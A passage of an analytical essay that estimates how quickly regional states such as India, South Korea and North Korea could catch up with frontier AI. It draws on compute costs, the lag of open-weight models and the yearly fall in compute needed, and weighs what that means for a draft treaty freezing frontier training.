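The second row uses an estimate of 5.8 × 10^24 operations from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. All the training figures exclude staff, data and failed experiments. Buying chips also costs much more than renting them. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, 23,000 H100s would cost about $720 million, not including the data centre to house them.

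Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on examples of a particular task. The calculation in the third row covers only the arithmetic. Changing all the parameters of a very large model takes far more memory than 16 chips have, so a small team would instead add a small set of parameters and train only those. Preparing a billion tokens of good examples, say of intercepted radio traffic in Pashto, would almost certainly cost more than the computing. Fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use abilities it already has, so it would not turn Kimi K2.5 into a frontier model.

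Running a model requires enough chip memory to hold its weights. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so 16 of them hold 1.28 terabytes, just enough for the one-terabyte models that Barnett describes as the top open ones. Sixteen H100s is also the largest cluster that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. The newest models are becoming too large for such a cluster. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek-V4, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, its weights would take up 1.4 terabytes.

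Renting an open model by the token costs even less. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had models attack a simulated company network, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. An attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. DeepSeek's model also got less far into the network. North Korea's hackers can afford any of these prices, so open models appeal to them mainly because nobody can ban the account.

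### How far behind the open models are

The published estimates of the gap run from about three months to ten, depending on what is measured and when.

- On general ability, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It had put the gap at about three months in October 2025.
- On hacking, AISI measured four to seven months this summer, down from six to ten in 2025. Epoch AI's own estimate in October was six to seven, as listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.
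- *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months on private ones.

The difference between public and private tests is a reason to trust the longer estimates. A developer can train a model, deliberately or not, on questions already online, but a state that wants the model for its own purposes will care more about how it handles new ones. An estimate in months also doesn't show how much changed in that time. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, closed models released in April 2026, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen. AISI does not claim that open models will match these jumps after the usual delay.

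The lag may soon grow. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes moves in November by Washington and the American laboratories to cut off three things Chinese developers have relied on: smuggled Nvidia chips, chips rented abroad, and the outputs of American models, which they use to train their own. He puts the American lead at nine months, up from three to six months. India and Iran did nothing to provoke these measures, but if they work, both countries will fall further behind along with the Chinese companies whose models they download.

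For many purposes, including some cyberattacks, a lag of six or nine months behind the best models hardly matters. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open model, had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each.

### How fast the cost of an ability falls

Besides downloading models, regional rivals can train their own cheaply, as the compute needed to reach a given ability falls every year. Barnett cites a range of 3-fold to 60-fold for this yearly fall, but the two ends measure somewhat different things.

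The threefold figure comes from models from 2012 to 2023 and covers only pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty, looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and included the later stages. For each level of test score, it found the model that had reached that level with the least training compute by each date, then drew a line through the results. One way of averaging the lines gives a 60-fold fall in the compute needed per year, and another gives 16-fold. These estimates concern catching up, meaning how little compute a developer needs to repeat what someone else has already done, which is the relevant question for a regional state.

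The method is fragile, with rates for individual score levels ranging from about 2-fold to about 30,000-fold. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one critic attributed the high result to two inefficient models, then withdrew the point when a rerun without them gave 44-fold and 16-fold. The critic still thought the method overstated progress, because newer models are better tuned to the tests, but agreed that threefold was too low.

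Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Its author's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. An earlier study, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated about sixfold.

Two models in Epoch AI's data show why the estimates are so unstable. Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch's index of general ability and GPT-5 scores 150, a difference well within the margin of error. GPT-5 came out less than six months earlier and took about eleven times as much compute. At that pace, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability would fall more than 100-fold in a year. But Epoch marks its compute estimate for GPT-5 as speculative, and Kaplan says that public estimates for Claude models, at least, have typically been too high.

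### A small cluster two years from now

Suppose a regional state has 1,000 H100s, about half as many as Israel-1. They cost roughly $31 million at 2025 prices. In 100 days they perform about 4.3 × 10^23 operations, less than half a percent of a 10^26-operation training run. Two years later, the same chips can achieve more with the same number of operations.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Gain over two years | Equivalent run with today's methods |
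|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9 | 3.9 × 10^24 |
| 10-fold | 100 | 4.3 × 10^25 |
| 60-fold | 3,600 | 1.6 × 10^27 |

At the low rate, the state could carry out a training run comparable in size to those Chinese developers used for their open models a year ago. At the high rate, it could surpass most of the Claude models released in 2026. In both cases, the draft treaty would require approval for the run but not ban it, because the run stays below 10^24 operations.

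The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 400, so the result is only a rough guide. It is also uncertain because some improvements help large training runs more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes whose benefits grow with scale. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which beat the older design by a factor of 6.3 in tiny experiments and by 26 in experiments 30 times as large. The study had to extrapolate from experiments of at most 10^18 operations. A cluster of 1,000 H100s is big enough to benefit from both changes, but the next such change may help only training runs of 10^25 operations or more.

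The state would also need to know the methods. Some are published and some leak, but the leading laboratories keep others secret. A good part of catching up seems to come from distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's ability with about 3% of the training compute. A team without access to a stronger model couldn't use distillation to catch up.

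The past rate may not continue. OpenAI has published how well 13 of its models predict text from its own codebase. Using these results, Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs may explain some of this, so it is not a sevenfold increase in efficiency, but it makes forecasts based on the years before 2026 look dated.

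### How steep the ladder is, even for China

Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and from that estimated how many Huawei chips were inside. Their estimate is equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% chance that the true number is between 36,000 and 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power.

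Builders began clearing Huawei's Horinger site in October 2023, and the first building began operating in June 2025. In *Huawei Horinger* (2026), Epoch AI puts the cost of the operational buildings and their chips at about $6.4 billion and expects the site to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. China has plenty of electricity, so Huawei's problem is chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect the company to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia.

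The next table shows how long each group of chips would take to perform 10^26 operations if it did nothing else. It counts a B200 as 2.5 H100s, as Cottier and Bye do, and treats every chip in India's first round as an H100.

| Chips | H100-equivalents | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | About 1.1 million | 2 days |
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | 1 month |
| Chips secured by South Korea's government | About 52,000 | 6 weeks |
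| India's first round | About 19,000 | 4 months |
| Israel-1 | 2,048 | 3 years |
| The draft treaty's unmonitored limit | 16 | 400 years |

South Korea and India have more computing power than one might expect, because they can buy from Nvidia. On paper, South Korea's government has secured nearly two-thirds as much as Horinger has. But Horinger is one campus, while the South Korean and Indian chips are divided among many users, and India's are spread across ten suppliers as well. Colossus 2 could also repeat the whole training run every other day. Laboratories use that capacity to try out ideas, most of which fail, and India could make only about three attempts a year.

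Pakistan, Iran and North Korea are missing from the table because none has a known cluster worth listing. They have no starting point for building frontier AI unless they rent or steal computing power.

### Could they upset a freeze at the top?

There is a decent case that if the United States and China stopped training larger models, it would not matter what the regional states did. Pakistan, Iran and North Korea could not train anything close to today's best models for years. India and South Korea could try, but only with American chips. All five would also lose their main source of free progress if Beijing stopped its developers from building stronger open models. Anyone using Chinese open models is now less than a year behind the frontier without training anything. Barnett adds that only a fairly small number of researchers can advance the frontier, so other governments might notice if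 someone recruited them for a secret project.

The opposing argument is that a freeze would make it easier for lagging countries to catch up, because the frontier would stop advancing. The cluster of 1,000 H100s would need a 230-fold gain in efficiency to match a training run of 10^26 operations that uses today's methods. That would take about five years if efficiency improves 3-fold a year, a little over two years at 10-fold, and 16 months at 60-fold. The 10-fold estimate is close to the couple of years that Scher and colleagues allow for the next developer to catch up if the US and China pause. Barnett also notes that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing quickly, although most AI chips are still in the United States.

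Kaplan's disclosure strengthens this case. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called it "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring compute, since dangerous models might need less compute than the planners assumed. Another commenter replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need, and guessed that Anthropic's strongest models took about three times as much as the rest. A factor of three amounts to a delay of one year at the slow rate and about three months at the fast one.

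Both cases assume a rate at which methods would improve during the freeze, and past rates are a poor guide to it. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so laboratories that could no longer run large experiments would probably discover less, and the draft treaty would restrict research directly. Improvements in data would be harder to stop, because a team in Bengaluru or Seoul could keep producing cleaner and artificially generated data with existing models. Epoch AI suspects that such data drove much of the recent progress. The 60-fold rate therefore looks unlikely under a freeze, while the 3-fold rate looks possible for a while. A limit on frontier training would then last several years before small clusters undermined it, provided governments lowered the threshold as methods improved.

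Large clusters outside the agreement would undermine it sooner. South Korea would probably be the first regional state to reach the old frontier, since it has the chips, the money and a plan to start in March. Washington could stop South Korea fairly easily by holding back Nvidia's deliveries. India buys the same chips but has no US alliance to protect, so it would have less reason to stop before Washington cut off its supply.
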